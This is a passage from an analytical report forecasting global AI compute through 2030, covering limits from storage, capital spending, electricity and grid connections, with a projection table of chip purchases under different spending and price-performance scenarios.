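Storage is a weaker limit, because it costs so little compared with chips. The largest AI data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100e, which would take about 650,000 GB300s, and those chips would cost around $26 billion. If it also needed ten exabytes of disk, the disks would cost $170 million at the $17 per terabyte that Seagate's data-centre customers paid on average in the third quarter of 2026. That is less than 1% of the cost of the chips, and a developer would pay several times as much to avoid leaving the chips idle. However, Seagate and Western Digital have sold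 their data-centre output through 2027, so a buyer without a contract could face a delay that paying more wouldn't easily avoid. Ordinary server DRAM is in a similar position, though it makes up more of the cost.

### Whether budgets can keep growing

Wall Street's consensus forecast of AI spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January 2026 to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) expected five companies to spend more than $690 billion. By October, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. These totals include buildings, power equipment and some projects unrelated to AI. Extrapolation has worked well for spending so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, as Epoch AI had projected.

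The companies are running out of their own money, though. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, was growing about 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and exceed it by 38% a year later and by 91% after two years. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon has sold bonds. Outside investors can fill the gap for a while, but they can change their minds faster than a company can revise a five-year plan.

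The size of the economy sets a more distant limit. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes an economic model in which investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, because AI that automates work earns enough to pay for the investment. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and this result depends on AI becoming able to automate that work. S&P Global (2026) forecasts much slower growth, with revenue from infrastructure for training and running AI rising from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030, or 31% a year.

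### Electricity and construction time

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so most of those opening in 2028 must be under construction by the end of 2026. This makes near-term supply easier to forecast, because analysts can count the sites. A sudden increase in budgets would also raise prices well before it raised capacity.

Electricity seems to limit how fast AI compute grows more than how large it eventually gets. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run's GPUs would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs, and that companies could expand the power supply with gas or solar within three to five years of deciding to. It expected AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 GW by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. If the United States has 70% of the 30 GW given in Europe 2031, it had already reached about 21 GW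 by the start of 2026.

Grid connections are still a serious obstacle. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple, but finds that supply-chain bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. In November 2026 the agency projected that all data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice as much as in 2025. It found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and that some will never go ahead.

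### A projection to 2030

If spending on AI chips stays at its 2025 level of $196 billion a year, the capacity bought each year will grow at the same rate as price-performance. AI Impacts found a rate close to 20% a year for the cheapest GPUs at launch from 2007 to 2020. The trends of Del Sozzo and colleagues imply about 37% for Nvidia's best data-centre chip of each year, and Epoch AI's rate is 49%. Over five years, growth of 20%, 37% or 49% a year would multiply the capacity bought annually by 2.5, 4.8 or 7.3, respectively.

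The table also includes two faster rates of spending growth, S&P Global's 31% a year and the hyperscalers' recent 70%. Each entry gives the capacity bought in 2030 as a multiple of the capacity bought in 2025, followed by the total sold by the end of 2030. The totals start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, including 13.6 million sold that year, and don't subtract retired chips.

| Growth in spending | Chip spending in 2030 | Price-performance +20% a year | +37% a year | +49% a year |
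|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $196 billion | 2.5×; 140 million | 4.8×; 210 million | 7.3×; 280 million |
| 31% a year | $750 billion | 9.5×; 340 million | 18×; 560 million | 28×; 780 million |
| 70% a year | $2.8 trillion | 35×; 940 million | 69×; 1.6 billion | 104×; 2.3 billion |

Even with flat spending and the slowest price trend, the total grows sevenfold. Purchases in 2025 made up two thirds of everything sold until then, so repeating them each year adds a lot. The choice of price trend changes the capacity bought in 2030 by a factor of three but the total by only about two, because the total includes earlier years, when the trends were closer together. Spending matters more, since raising its growth from zero to 70% a year multiplies the 2030 purchases by 14.

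The power forecasts rule out some of the table's entries. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW, which would run about 250 million H100e at 1.5 kilowatts each. Chips will need less power by then. If their energy efficiency improves 28% a year, the trend that Epoch AI used, a new H100e would need about 0.44 kilowatts in 2030. If all running chips averaged half a kilowatt per H100e, 370 GW would run about 740 million. All the entries with flat spending and two of the three with 31% growth fit within that limit, but none of those with 70% growth do. The 370 GW forecast is for a year later than the table's entries.

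If spending grew 70% a year, buyers would therefore be competing for hardware that factories couldn't make or grids couldn't power, and much of the money would go into higher prices. A forecast that combines this spending growth with the full price-performance trend overstates compute purchases, because it treats money that goes to suppliers' profits as if it bought more hardware. If a 1% higher price increases the supply of hardware by 2%, a 14-fold budget buys only 5.9 times as much hardware. With price-performance otherwise growing 37% a year, compute purchases in 2030 would then be 28 times those of 2025 instead of 69 times. If a 1% higher price increases supply by only 0.5%, they would be 12 times as large.

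### Room for the largest developers

A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for some time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, the product of 2.25-fold growth in world supply and 1.5-fold growth in the company's share.

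Individual training runs have more room to grow. According to Epoch AI, the largest used about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025, so a run could in principle grow 40-fold without any new chips. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, the largest run would need all installed capacity after about five and a half years. Its share would stop growing much sooner, because developers compete for capacity and need some of it to serve customers.
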